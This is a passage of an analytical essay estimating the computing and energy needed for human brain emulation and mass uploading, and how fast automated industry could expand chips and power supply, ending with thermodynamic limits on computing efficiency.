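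The 2025 estimates are lower than the roadmap's estimates for detailed models. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain would take 300,000 to 4 million FLOP/s per neuron, using models with one or five compartments, and about 10^14 FLOP/s in total. At the same rate per neuron, the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would need between 3×10^16 and 3×10^17 FLOP/s.

Mass uploading might need more hardware for memory than for arithmetic. Each of those mouse neurons takes 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. At that rate, a human brain would need between 1.3 and 2.6 million gigabytes, while a recent Nvidia chip, the Blackwell Ultra, holds 288. Storing one person would take 4,500 to 9,000 such chips, many more than the arithmetic requires. Zanichelli and colleagues name memory and the connections between chips as the main hardware bottlenecks for mammalian brains. Counting operations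 alone could seriously understate how much hardware mass uploading would need, unless engineers built machines with a different balance of memory and arithmetic.

*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives a range of 8.6×10^16 to 1.7×10^18 FLOP/s for the human brain. It multiplies 86 billion neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 operations per spike and by the highest rate at which a neuron can fire, 1,000 to 2,000 times a second. According to Sandberg, the brain only has enough energy for an average of about three spikes per neuron per second, so the published range is better read as a capacity that the brain never uses. At three spikes a second, the same multiplication gives about 3×10^14 to 3×10^15 FLOP/s.

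Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, instead asked how much computing would be enough to perform any task that a brain can perform. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four estimation methods. His estimate for learning and the signals between neurons is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, and he argues that the brain's other signalling wouldn't add much. He thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough.

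That figure doesn't quite fit uploads, though people often quote it for them. A machine could match a person at every task using software that has nothing in common with the person's brain. It would not be that person, with their memories and habits, and an emulation may be unable to use the shortcuts that reduced the machine's computing needs.

An upload also needs a simulated body and surroundings. The roadmap estimates that the body would take about 10^14 FLOP/s and a convincing environment for all the senses several times that. These amounts are negligible if the brain takes 10^18 FLOP/s, but they add substantially to the total if it takes 10^15. People who shared a virtual room could share much of the computation needed to simulate it.

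My best working range for an emulation with simple neurons is 10^16 to 10^18 FLOP/s, but the true figure could be much higher if neurons' internal electrical or chemical details matter. The first emulations would probably need the most computing, because once one worked, researchers could remove details and see whether the person changed.

### Whether energy rules it out

The physicist Lawrence Krauss has argued that machines are unlikely to rival human minds in the near term because they would use too much power. In a passage that Sandberg quotes, Krauss says a computer with a human mind's storage and processing would need more than 10 terawatts, about half of humanity's total power use. A brain uses about 10 watts, which is 10^12 times less, so computers' efficiency would have to double 40 times to match it. At one doubling every three years, that would take 120 years.

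Sandberg replies that Krauss must have assumed the brain needs an unusually large amount of computation. At 25 billionths of a joule per operation, which Sandberg takes as the average for the world's computers, 10 terawatts would power 4×10^20 operations a second. That is more than most estimates of what the brain needs, and graphics chips of the time would have raised the figure to 10^22. He also points out that efficiency had been doubling nearly twice as fast as Krauss assumes, which would cut the 120 years to 63, and that AI doesn't have to work the way a brain does.

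Sandberg's average is itself about 20 times too high, because he calculated it as if computers used the whole world's electricity supply, about 2.5 terawatts. His own figure for general-purpose computing, one petawatt-hour a year, is 0.11 terawatts. The correction helps his case, because each operation then uses about a billionth of a joule and Krauss's 10 terawatts would again power 10^22 operations a second.

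At 10^12 FLOP per joule, 10 terawatts supports 10^25 FLOP/s. Krauss would therefore be right about present hardware only if an emulation had to track the brain's metabolism, at level 6. A mind that ran at 10^16 FLOP/s would draw 10 kilowatts, which is 500 times what a brain uses and about as much as a few electric ovens.

In *On the simulation (and energy costs) of human intelligence*, the roboticist Alan Winfield conjectures more generally that simulating a complex system in any non-trivial way always takes more energy than the system uses, and that the gap widens as the simulation becomes more faithful. One of his two examples is the nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. He estimates that simulating its nervous system takes 9 joules an hour, about 2,000 times the 0.004 joules a living worm uses.

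The 9 joules come from his earlier work on simulated robots with neural networks about the size of the worm's, so they are the energy one program used on the computers he considered. With Izhikevich's figures and 10^12 FLOP per joule, simulating 302 Hodgkin-Huxley neurons would take about 1.3 joules an hour, and simulating 302 Izhikevich neurons would take about 0.014. The second figure leaves out synapses and the body, but it is only 3.5 times the worm's own energy use, so chips four times as efficient would bring it below the worm's.

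Winfield's other example is the 2016 match in which DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. He says Lee burned about 170 Calories in a two-hour game, and AlphaGo used around 50,000 times as much energy. Since 170 Calories over two hours is 99 watts, AlphaGo would have drawn 4.9 megawatts, or 1 megawatt if the ratio refers only to Lee's 20-watt brain. Both figures are poor evidence of what simulating Lee would require, because AlphaGo was designed to play Go well, not to simulate him.

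The comparison is also badly out of date as a test of how much energy machines need for mental work. The reported efficiencies Sharma cites for running language models on recent Nvidia systems work out to 10^12 to 10^13 FLOP per joule. At that rate, a model with 100 billion active parameters would use 0.02 to 0.2 joules per token. A 500-word page is about 650 tokens, so it would use 13 to 130 joules. Someone who needs an hour to write the page uses 72,000 joules in the brain alone. Even if the model wrote a hundred tokens of hidden reasoning for every token on the page, it would use at most 13,000 joules.

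This leaves out training. At 10^12 FLOP per joule, a training run the size of GPT-4's would take 2×10^13 joules, roughly the energy 200 people get from food in their first 30 years. But millions of people then use the trained model. For ordinary written work, AI can already use less energy than a person.

The conjecture can't be right as a general law either. A computer model of a star runs on a few megawatts or less, while the Sun gives off 3.8×10^26 watts. Winfield would presumably answer that such a model leaves nearly everything out, and a perfect copy of every particle might well use more energy than the original. But an upload only has to include what affects the person's thoughts and behaviour. At 10^16 FLOP/s, it would use the same 20 watts as a brain once hardware reached 5×10^14 FLOP per joule. That is 500 times better than Sharma's figure for 2026, but it would break no known law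 of physics.

### Eight billion uploads

Suppose everyone now alive became an upload, living at ordinary speed and needing 10^16 FLOP/s. The total is

8×10^9 × 10^16 = 8×10^25 FLOP/s

Emulating eight billion people would take 8×10^25 FLOP per second, between 7,000 and 44,000 times Sharma's estimate of AI computing in 2024. At 10^12 FLOP per joule, this would need 8×10^13 watts, four times humanity's present energy use. At 3×10^19 FLOP per joule, close to the most that Landauer's limit would allow if each operation erased about a dozen bits, it would need 2.7 megawatts, which a single large wind farm could supply.

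| FLOP/s per mind at normal speed | Speed | Total FLOP/s | Power at 10^12 FLOP/J | Power at 3×10^19 FLOP/J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 1× | 8×10^25 | 4 times world energy use | 2.7 MW |
| 10^18 | 1× | 8×10^27 | 400 times | 270 MW |
| 10^16 | 1,000× | 8×10^28 | 4,000 times | 2.7 GW |
| 10^18 | 1,000× | 8×10^30 | 400,000 times | 270 GW |

Hardware efficiency affects the answer most, changing it by more than seven orders of magnitude, while the other two assumptions together change it by five.

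With fairly modest improvements in chips, a population of uploads might run on roughly today's world energy supply rather than four times as much, since uploads don't need heated houses or cars. Humanity now uses about 2.5 kilowatts per person, including transport, heating and industry. An upload at 10^16 FLOP/s would use the same amount on chips that perform 4×10^12 FLOP per joule, which is about the B200 chip's peak on 16-bit numbers. At 10^18 FLOP/s each, uploads would need chips a hundred times more efficient than that.

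Such a total would not necessarily depart from the trend, either. If the stock of AI chips kept tripling every year from its July 2026 level, it would reach 8×10^25 in a little over six years, even without uploads.

### Faster minds, seen from inside and outside

Spigler (2018), in *The Temporal Singularity*, considers a small simulated society of intelligent agents that do research faster than people outside it. Assuming each agent needs 10^16 FLOP/s to run at normal speed, he suggests that 10^18 to 10^21 FLOP/s in total could be enough for tens or hundreds of fast agents to start improving their own hardware and software. Even 10^21 FLOP/s is only about 1% of the AI computing that existed in mid-2026, so such a society could change the world while using very little of the world's computing.

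Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, asks how a virtual society would experience an explosion in its computing power. If the extra computing speeds up the people and their virtual surroundings equally, they notice no change within their world, because their clocks speed up as much as their conversations. If they can look out, the real world seems to have slowed down. If the extra computing is used to add more people instead, nobody thinks faster, although the larger society may invent things faster.

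People outside would see the virtual world speed up. For a while they could record events there and play them back in slow motion, but they would fall further and further behind. Hutter thinks they would eventually be unable to follow any of it, and that a society which compressed its information very efficiently might look like random noise to them.

He also separates an inward explosion, in which a fixed amount of matter becomes ever more efficient computers, from an outward one, in which more and more matter becomes computers of the same efficiency. An inward explosion raises operations per joule and need not affect anyone else, while an outward one takes power and materials that outsiders soon have to compete for. Running eight billion uploads would be an outward explosion at 10^12 FLOP per joule, but at 3×10^19 it would be an inward one that people living nearby might never notice.

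Uploads running a thousand times faster than humans would experience a year in under nine hours. If they wanted more computers and the factory took three years to build, they would wait 3,000 years by their own clocks. They could design the factory quickly, but their speed wouldn't make construction any faster. Spigler makes a similar point about experiments and manufacturing, which he thinks may limit how much speed is worth having. Past some point, the uploads would probably do better to use extra computing for something other than speed.

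### Replacing people and copying them

Moving eight billion people into computers would raise demand once, to 8×10^25 FLOP/s, and it would stay there unless the population grew, people chose to run faster, or the software changed. Copying emulations has no similar stopping point, because each extra copy needs only memory and computing time.

The economist Robin Hanson argues that competition would drive the copying of uploads. Suppose an emulated engineer earns w dollars an hour and costs c dollars an hour to run. As long as w is larger than c, anyone with the file and spare hardware can profit by running another copy, which is already trained. Each new copy competes with the existing ones, so wages fall until w equals c and copying is no longer profitable. Emulated workers would then earn just enough to pay for their own computing, and biological humans doing the same jobs would earn no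 more than that.

Whether this process starts depends on the cost per brain. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour and 10^12 FLOP per joule, the electricity to run a mind at 10^16 FLOP/s costs a dollar an hour. At 10^18 FLOP/s it costs 100 dollars an hour, more than most workers earn, and at the roadmap's 10^22 it costs a million dollars an hour. The chips are an additional cost. An emulation could therefore work perfectly and still remain a scientific curiosity with few copies for years, until computing became cheap enough.

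When emulation first became profitable, however, the supply of chips would be limited. Would-be employers of emulated engineers would bid against each other and against everyone else who wanted computing. The rent on chips would rise, so c would rise towards w while w fell. Other users would give up their machines, and total computing would barely change at first. Hanson's process would raise physical compute only later, as companies responded to high rents by building more chips and power stations. Wages would not fall to the bare cost of making and powering the hardware until enough of it had been built to meet demand.

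Better emulation software could raise or lower the total number of operations. If programmers find a way to run each mind with half the operations, running costs halve and employers want more copies. Total operations rise if employers want more than twice as many copies, and fall if they want fewer than that. The outcome depends on the elasticity of demand for labour, which nobody has measured for a labour force that can grow a thousandfold.

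Hanson expects very fast growth. Hutter recounts his observation that the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. A similar jump could cut the doubling time to a month or even a week. If computing grew along with an economy that doubled monthly, it would grow 4,000-fold in a year, compared with threefold now, which would easily count as sharp. But two earlier jumps are weak evidence for a third, and an economy can keep doubling every month only if its factories can build copies of themselves about that quickly.

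The demand for minds that aren't workers may be more limited. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, forecasts the number of AI systems with traits such as stable goals, a personality and general intelligence. These are AIs, not uploads, but the economics overlaps. He thinks there could be hundreds of millions by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, most of them companions, assistants and game characters. The number of companions depends on how many humans want one, so it can't grow without limit. The number of AIs that replace office workers or take part in simulations doesn't depend on the human population in this way, and these AIs account for most of the very large totals in his estimates. Shiller expects the number of digital minds to be limited more by people's interest and comfort than by computing. Hanson's argument applies to paid work that nobody needs a human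 to do, where those limits are weakest.

### How close brain emulation is

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Researchers have complete wiring diagrams for *C. elegans* and adult fruit flies, and models of the fly's whole brain have correctly predicted some of its neurons' responses in feeding and grooming. For the mouse, the largest densely reconstructed piece is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain, with some 120,000 neurons. Researchers have also reconstructed a similar piece of human cortex with about 16,000 cells, of which people have fully checked 104.

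The cost per reconstructed neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to roughly $100 for recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 each, a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion. *Building Brains on a Computer*, by Schons, reports that in 2023 the Wellcome Trust put the cost of a mouse brain at $200 to $300 million for the images and another $7 to $21 billion for people to correct the tracing. AI now makes far fewer tracing errors, and Zanichelli and colleagues say that for pieces of a cubic millimetre, checking costs about as much as taking the images. Further progress in AI seems most likely to help with tracing and checking.

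Emulating a brain takes more than a wiring diagram, which doesn't show how strongly each synapse acts or how the brain's chemistry changes the circuit. Nobody has recorded every spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal, even a worm. Teams have used large clusters of graphics chips to run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, but the neurons were simplified and the connections weren't copied from a real person's brain. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation a few decades away.

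How suddenly uploading affected computing would depend on which of the technologies it needs arrived last. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) generated 100,000 scenarios from rough guesses about computing, scanning and neuroscience. Of the scenarios in which emulation succeeded, half had it by 2064. Computing came last in 56% of them, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. Where computing came last, the first emulation needed a machine costing between a million and a billion dollars, and copies became common only as hardware got cheaper. In some of those scenarios, a single emulation used more power than the world's entire electricity production.

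In the scenarios where neuroscience or scanning was the last technology to arrive, there was already enough computing to run emulations. In many of these, a million dollars could pay for up to a thousand emulations from the start. In the extreme ones it could pay for billions, though Sandberg is unsure how seriously to take those. Since he wrote, AI companies have built computing on a scale that brain research would never have funded, while nobody has emulated even a mouse. That makes it more likely that enough computing will exist before the other technologies are ready. Enormous numbers of emulated people could then start running within weeks, on chips switched over from other work.

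## How fast the hardware and power could be built

Switching existing chips to new work is quick, but raising the world's total computing means building more chips, power stations and cooling systems, which now takes years. Some researchers think AI and robots could make this much faster, because automated factories could build more automated factories.

### How long construction takes now

Memory is one of the tightest limits in 2026. AI chips need a lot of fast memory, and SK Hynix, a South Korean company that supplies it to Nvidia, expects the shortage to last through 2030. Customers have already booked more than half of the company's capacity for 2027 and 2028 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). New factories won't help soon, because they take three to five years to go from groundbreaking to meaningful output (TechInsights, *Why the AI Memory Shortage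 Could Keep DRAM and NAND Prices High*). SK Hynix's plant in Indiana should open its cleanroom in the second half of 2028 and reach volume production in the third quarter of 2029 (The Korea Times, 2026, *SK hynix to start US AI chip output in 2029*).

Part of the delay is physical, because manufacturing is becoming more complex (Wang, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years*). The big producers are also deliberately putting profit ahead of volume, according to the market research company IDC (2026). SK Hynix took in about 105 trillion won ($78 billion) in one quarter of 2026 and planned to spend at least 40 trillion won on new capacity in the whole year. Its share price had halved since mid-year, partly because investors feared that AI spending would slow, so it had good reason not to overbuild. It can also move faster when it wants to. In June it brought the schedule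 for its huge Yongin site forward by 12 years, though it warned that even this would not meet demand (Wang, 2026, *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years*).

Electrical equipment takes almost as long. Global Data Center Hub's *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (2026) cites a survey in which large power transformers took an average of 128 weeks from order to delivery, and the largest took 144. So developers order equipment before they have customers. Chevron, for example, ordered seven large gas turbines about two years before it signed the contract to sell their electricity to Microsoft.

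Grid infrastructure takes even longer to build. According to Mercer (2026), in *Why some data centers wait years for electricity*, a data centre takes one to three years to build, while the grid infrastructure that powers it takes five to 15. Gillett (2026), in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, says America has enough electricity for its data centres but has trouble getting it to them. Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, also cites local opposition and shortages of skilled workers.

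Even so, the stock of AI computing has roughly tripled every year. AI started with a tiny share of the world's electricity and chip production, so it could grow quickly by taking a larger share of both. That share can't rise indefinitely, so the stock will eventually grow only as fast as industry can expand.

### Factories that build factories

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar describe three stages by which industry might speed up. In the first, AI would direct human workers. It could watch them through phone cameras, advise each one in real time and reorganise whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this would double what each worker produces, that better-run firms would triple output, and that office workers moving into manual jobs would double it again. Together, these changes would raise output about tenfold. They would require no new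 robots, but the gain would happen only once.

Robots would then take over physical work, including making more robots and factories, so growth could become self-reinforcing. Eventually, very small machines (nanotechnology) might do the building, because smaller machines are quicker to make.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate how fast robots could multiply using data on American manufacturers, which each year add value worth about half of their buildings and equipment. If everything they made were more buildings and equipment, their capital would double in about two years, and better management by AI might cut this to a year or less. As a check, Davidson and Hadshar consider a $100,000 humanoid robot that does $240,000 of work a year. It would pay for itself in five months, but building new factories that quickly would be very expensive, so they again estimate a doubling time of around a year.

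These figures are rough. An appendix to the same note concludes that the first doublings would take "a few years". The latest doubling of the world's robots took six years. But solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every two years when demand was strong, with humans doing the work.

Growth could also accelerate, because goods usually get cheaper as industries gain experience making them. Davidson and Hadshar expect between one and five doublings of the robot stock before its growth rate doubles. If the first doubling took a year and the pace doubled after every three doublings, nine doublings would take just over five years. They base their speed limit on animals, since fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. But these animals eat food that other organisms have already made, whereas robots would need mines, power stations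 and chip factories, so animal doubling times are a generous limit for robots.

### Binder's calculation

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, makes a much more detailed estimate in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He starts from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. For example, the entry for aluminium smelting gives the electricity and ore that go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. His tables cover 398 American industries in 2017, and he combines them with data on how much equipment each industry owns and how quickly it wears out.

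Let x be a list of every industry's yearly output. Leaving out foreign trade, all of it has to go somewhere:

x = A·x + D·x + B·(dx/dt) + c

A·x is what industries use up making other goods, such as the steel in a car. D·x replaces worn-out equipment, and c is what people consume. B is the stock of equipment and buildings needed per unit of yearly output, so B·(dx/dt) is the new capital that lets industries expand.

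To find the fastest possible growth, Binder sets c to zero and has every industry grow at the same rate, g. Then dx/dt equals g·x, which leaves

x − A·x − D·x = g·B·x

The left side is what remains each year after upkeep, and the right side is the new capital that growth at rate g requires. Only one value of g works without giving some industry a negative output. This is the fastest growth rate the economy can sustain, and the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find it.

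To illustrate the equation, suppose there is only one industry, and each dollar of its yearly output uses up 40 cents of materials, wears out 10 cents of machinery and requires a dollar's worth of machines. That leaves 50 cents for new machines, so the stock grows at a continuous rate of 50% a year and doubles in about 17 months. A real economy can't grow this fast today because it would have nobody to run the extra machines, but robots that could run them would remove that limit.

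Binder adds the cost of robots and computing. He assumes a robot body costs $30,000 and uses Carlsmith's estimate that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match a human brain. He then allows for poorer ores and more expensive energy, for the time construction takes, and for people consuming some of the output. The table converts his growth rates into doubling times, with each row adding to the assumptions in the row above.

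| What the model includes | Plants run as now | Round the clock, with normal stoppages | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 months | 10 months | 6 months |
| Cost of robots and computing | 15 months | 11 months | 7 months |
| More expensive mining and energy | 16 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| Construction delays | 18 months | 14 months | 9 months |
| Some output consumed | 36 months | 26 months | 15 months |

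Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two columns, which gives a doubling time of roughly a year if it reinvests everything. The result doesn't depend much on cheap robots. With plants running as they do now, making robots and computing ten times as expensive lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years. The result isn't specific to America either. With free labour, the same method gives an average of 1.3 years for wealthy countries, excluding Britain and Ireland, which Binder leaves out because of problems with their data.

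The calculation assumes that AI can do all the work but that no other technology improves. In Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder keeps to existing technology but lets industries change their methods. They stop building offices and use cheaper machines that wear out sooner. Because labour costs almost nothing, they also return to older processes that needed more workers and less equipment, such as those of a 1947 steel mill. The doubling time falls to between four and eight months, before allowing for consumption. This estimate is much less certain, because it depends on how much engineers could cut the cost of each kind of equipment and whether old methods could still make comparable goods.

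### Why energy would be slowest

These rates apply to an economy that already has the best mix of industries for growth. Machinery would make up 17% of its output, compared with 1% in America now. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) uses a simpler model with 71 industries to follow the changeover from today's economy. In this model, electricity generation grows relatively slowly because the industry is already large and new power stations need a lot of capital. Generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again, while the number of robots goes from almost none to tens of millions within a few years.

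Oil would run short early. Binder estimates that duplicating the economy's present buildings and equipment would take 700 to 1,000 billion of the about 1,500 billion barrels that remain recoverable. Building five times the present stock would take more oil than remains. Gas and coal would last longer, but burning them on that scale would do enormous damage to the climate. Running everything on solar panels, batteries and nuclear power would bring the doubling time closer to two years than one.

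This matters more for computing than for most industries, since chips are useless without electricity. However, the automated economy would not need an extraordinary number of chips. People work about 2,000 hours a year, so on Binder's assumptions replacing one worker takes an average of 0.23×10^15 FLOP/s. Replacing all of the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers would take 8×10^23 FLOP/s, about nine times the peak capacity of the AI chips that existed in mid-2026. At the current growth rate, the stock would reach that size in two years. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, data centres make up only half a percent of output. An industrial explosion would make it possible to build far more computing, but would not require it.

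### From doublings to watts

Humanity uses about 2×10^13 watts. Nine doublings would bring this to 10^16 watts, roughly a twentieth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. About 44 doublings would bring it to 3.8×10^26 watts, the entire output of the Sun. Most of the machinery would then have to be in space, because the Earth could not shed nearly that much heat.

| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Time to reach 10^16 W | Time to reach the Sun's output |
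|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 4,096-fold | 9 months | 3.7 years |
| One year | 2-fold | 9 years | 44 years |
| Ten years | 7% | 90 years | 440 years |

Computing would grow very quickly if power doubled every month, but nobody has shown how to build power stations that fast with existing technology. A doubling time of ten years is fairly close to the 15 years Hanson gives for the industrial economy.

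Binder's figures are near the middle row, but with a slower start. If the whole world followed his path for electricity, the first two doublings would take six years. The next seven would take 1.2 to 2 years each, so power would reach 10^16 watts after a total of about 14 to 20 years.

A yearly doubling would not make computing grow any faster than it does now, though it would transform the world. If computing's share of power stayed the same, the extra power would double the number of operations each year. Better chips might multiply that by another 1.25 to 1.35, as they have recently, for a total of 2.5 to 2.7× a year, slightly less than the present threefold growth. The main effect would be to let the current trend continue once AI was using as much of the existing power supply as it could. A doubling time of four months would sharply raise growth, to about 10× a year.

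### Reasons it might be slower

Most economists expect far less than any of this, typically a few percentage points of extra growth at most. Binder replies that such forecasts implicitly assume AI won't be able to do most kinds of work. The two sides disagree more about what AI will be able to do than about economics.

Jones and Tonetti (2026) give one reason to expect automation to be gradual. They estimate that about 2% of the tasks not yet automated become automated each year. At that rate, it would take 34 years to automate half of what remains. In their model, the remaining tasks are weak links that hold back the rest of the economy. The 2% is a very rough figure that they obtained with ChatGPT's Deep Research tool and plan to improve. It also may not apply to AI, which can learn new jobs in a way that past machines could not.

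Forecasts at the other extreme are at least as suspect. In the default scenario of GATE, a model linking investment in chips to economic growth, the world economy grows 23% in 2027, which astonished the hosts of the podcast episode *Techno prophets try macroeconomics*. That year is weeks away, and nothing suggests growth of that size.

Weak links do less to limit growth than they might seem to. If humans still had to do one task in 20, Binder points out, workers could leave the other 19 and production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of people. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, derive a more general formula. If a fraction f of tasks still needs humans and the rest become almost free, output rises by a factor of

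f^((1−ρ)/ρ)

where ρ is a negative number that measures how hard it is to make up for a shortage of one task with more of another. Binder's 20-fold corresponds to the worst case, in which no substitution is possible. If ρ is −1, the same 5% of tasks would allow a 400-fold increase. The formula leaves out the time it takes to build the machines, so it gives a limit on the size of the rise, not its speed.

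Long construction times are a more serious problem for computing. Suppose that capital could reproduce at 80% a year but each new piece took L years to start working. In the simple model from Part 3 of Binder's series, the growth rate is then

g = 0.8 × e^(−g×L)

Capital doubles in ten months without a delay, 14 months with a half-year delay, and 22 months with a two-year delay. The delay also limits how much better machines help. If it is two years, doubling the rate at which capital reproduces cuts the doubling time only from 22 months to 15.

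Binder assumes much shorter delays than chipmakers face. He notes that Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, and he argues that the average delay is only about half the construction time because builders buy materials as they go. But an advanced memory factory takes three to five years to build. If memory capacity doubled every year and factories took one year to build, the factories under construction would need as much capacity as all those already running. If they took four years, they would need 15 times as much. Companies as cautious as SK Hynix would never build on that scale, and even a determined government would have to find the specialised equipment. Unless AI could greatly shorten the construction of chip factories, chips might limit computing before energy did.

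The wait for transformers is weaker evidence. Binder's model leaves out such backlogs because they mostly reflect how many customers are ahead in the queue, not how long a transformer takes to make. Leaving them out is reasonable for an economy that has had time to expand its transformer factories, but in the first few years the queue would still delay new data centres.

Metals seem unlikely to slow growth much. Copper is the most worrying common metal, because the average grade of its ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5%. Binder estimates that if the economy were five times as large, mining each tonne would take twice as much equipment. But mining is a small part of the economy, and aluminium can replace copper in most wiring. He finds that declining ore grades would lower a growth rate of 0.79 a year by only about 0.02.

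Permits and public opposition are harder to model. Binder argues that if one state or country blocked automated industry, the industry would move to another, and the places that allowed it would soon be far richer. Erdil and Besiroglu make a similar argument from history. From the 1780s, England banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted exports of machinery, but people smuggled both out, and England gave up in the 1840s. Still, a gigawatt data centre is much harder to hide than a spinning machine, and Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that AI's large physical footprint makes it easier to regulate. Rules could slow construction considerably in the early years, particularly if the main countries agreed on them.

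Someone who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), objected that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. That seems right, because we can't infer from a maximum growth rate whether companies and governments would choose to reinvest nearly everything.

Erdil and Besiroglu try to estimate the odds of explosive growth. They consider nine objections, including regulation, shortages of energy and land, slow automation, and the difficulty of getting AI to behave reliably, and judge each one unlikely or very unlikely to prevent it. But the chance that at least one of the nine prevents it is higher than the chance for any particular one, and economic models may fail in conditions nobody has observed. They conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI becomes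 able to do nearly all human work.

One of their arguments concerns computing directly. In a model where the economy builds AI workers out of its savings, growth exceeds 30% a year if

cost per AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the fraction of output that the economy saves. At 2023 prices, a worker that needed 10^15 FLOP/s would cost about $15,000, and saving 20% would be enough. One that needed 10^16 FLOP/s, the low end of the working range for an emulated person, would cost $150,000, so the economy would have to save everything. Cheaper chips have since improved the odds for both.

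Erdil and Besiroglu count economic growth above 30% a year as explosive. If power grew at 30% a year and chips kept improving as they have recently, computing would grow to about 1.7 times its size each year, unless it took a larger share of the power. Computing would then be growing considerably more slowly than it does today, even though the economy would be growing roughly ten times as fast.

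## How many operations a joule can buy

A civilisation whose power supply grew slowly could still expand its computing quickly if its computers did more operations per joule. Thermodynamics limits how many operations an ordinary computer can do per joule. Today's chips are millions of times below that limit, but they will probably stop improving long before they reach it.

### Why erasing a bit costs energy

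In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that every computer must give off a minimum amount of heat for each bit it erases. The argument relies on entropy, which depends on W, the number of states a system might be in:

S = k ln W

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38×10^-23 joules per kelvin. A memory cell that is equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1 has two possible states. Once the computer has reset it to 0 it has only one, so its entropy has fallen by k ln 2. The second law of thermodynamics says total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. Heat Q flowing into surroundings at temperature T adds Q/T to their entropy, which gives

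Q ≥ kT ln 2

This is Landauer's limit. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, it is 2.9×10^-21 joules, so a joule can erase at most 3.5×10^20 bits.

A memory could be made of one gas molecule in a box, where the left half means 0 and the right half means 1. To reset it to 0 without checking where the molecule is, you push a piston in from the right until the molecule must be on the left. The molecule keeps bouncing off the piston, so pushing takes work. Even the slowest push takes kT ln 2 of work, all of which ends up as heat.

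Arithmetic erases bits because it usually outputs fewer numbers than it takes in. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) gives the example of a computer that replaces 2 and 2 with their sum, 4, which could also have come from 1 and 3. Davidson and colleagues use the same idea to convert Landauer's limit into a limit on operations per joule. An 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and outputs one, so it loses about 8 bits. They round this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps, which gives a ceiling of about 3×10^19 FLOP per joule.

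The conversion is rough, and the true ceiling could be lower or higher. The simplest way to multiply two 8-bit numbers takes 64 AND gates before any adding starts. If each gate discarded about one bit, the ceiling would be nearer 5×10^18 operations per joule. But a language model keeps its parameters after multiplying by them, so it may lose fewer than 8 bits each time. The gap is so large that a tenfold error hardly matters.

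### How far below the limit present chips are

Nvidia rates its B200 chip at about 9×10^15 8-bit operations per second on 1,000 watts, or roughly 10^13 operations per joule. The ceiling is about three million times higher than that, and 30 million times higher than Sharma's figure for real workloads, which is 10^12 operations per joule.

The peak figure assumes that every arithmetic unit is busy in every clock cycle. It also counts multiplications by zero that the chip skips, which doubles it. The sustained figure includes the energy used for cooling, networking, idle time and, above all, moving data. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives figures of around 150 femtojoules (10^-15 joules) for a 16-bit operation and around 5,000 for reading a single bit from memory. Fetching one 16-bit number therefore takes about 500 times as much energy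 as using it once. Chips reduce the energy spent on fetching by using each number many times before fetching another, but some programs allow more reuse than others.

The peak figure is better for estimating how far the circuits themselves could improve, while the sustained figure is the right one for calculating how much computing a power station can support. Engineers can raise the sustained figure by keeping data closer to the circuits that do the arithmetic, even if transistors stay the same.

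### What stops ordinary chips earlier

Nearly all chips use a design called CMOS, in which each wire and transistor input acts as a tiny capacitor. The chip charges the capacitor to represent a 1 and drains it to represent a 0. Each cycle of charging and draining turns CV² of energy into heat, where C is the capacitance and V is the voltage. Thornton (2026) points out in *RENESIS* that this loss doesn't depend on how fast the switch happens or on the resistance of the path. He puts it at about a million times Landauer's limit.

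Some of that margin protects the chip from noise. The chance that random heat motion knocks a bit over an energy barrier E is roughly e^(−E/kT). With a barrier of kT ln 2, the chance would be one half, and the memory would be useless. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second. If each transistor had one chance per cycle of being flipped by noise, a barrier of 60 kT, which is 87 times Landauer's limit, would allow about one error every nine days.

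Engineers could save energy by lowering the voltage, but a transistor never switches off completely. At room temperature, cutting the voltage on its input by 60 millivolts reduces the current by a factor of ten at best. Chips now run at about 0.7 volts. Well below that, leakage through transistors that should be off cancels the saving. Wires are another obstacle, because their capacitance per centimetre has barely changed as transistors have shrunk. Ho and colleagues looked at industry reports from 2007 to 2022 and found no real improvement.

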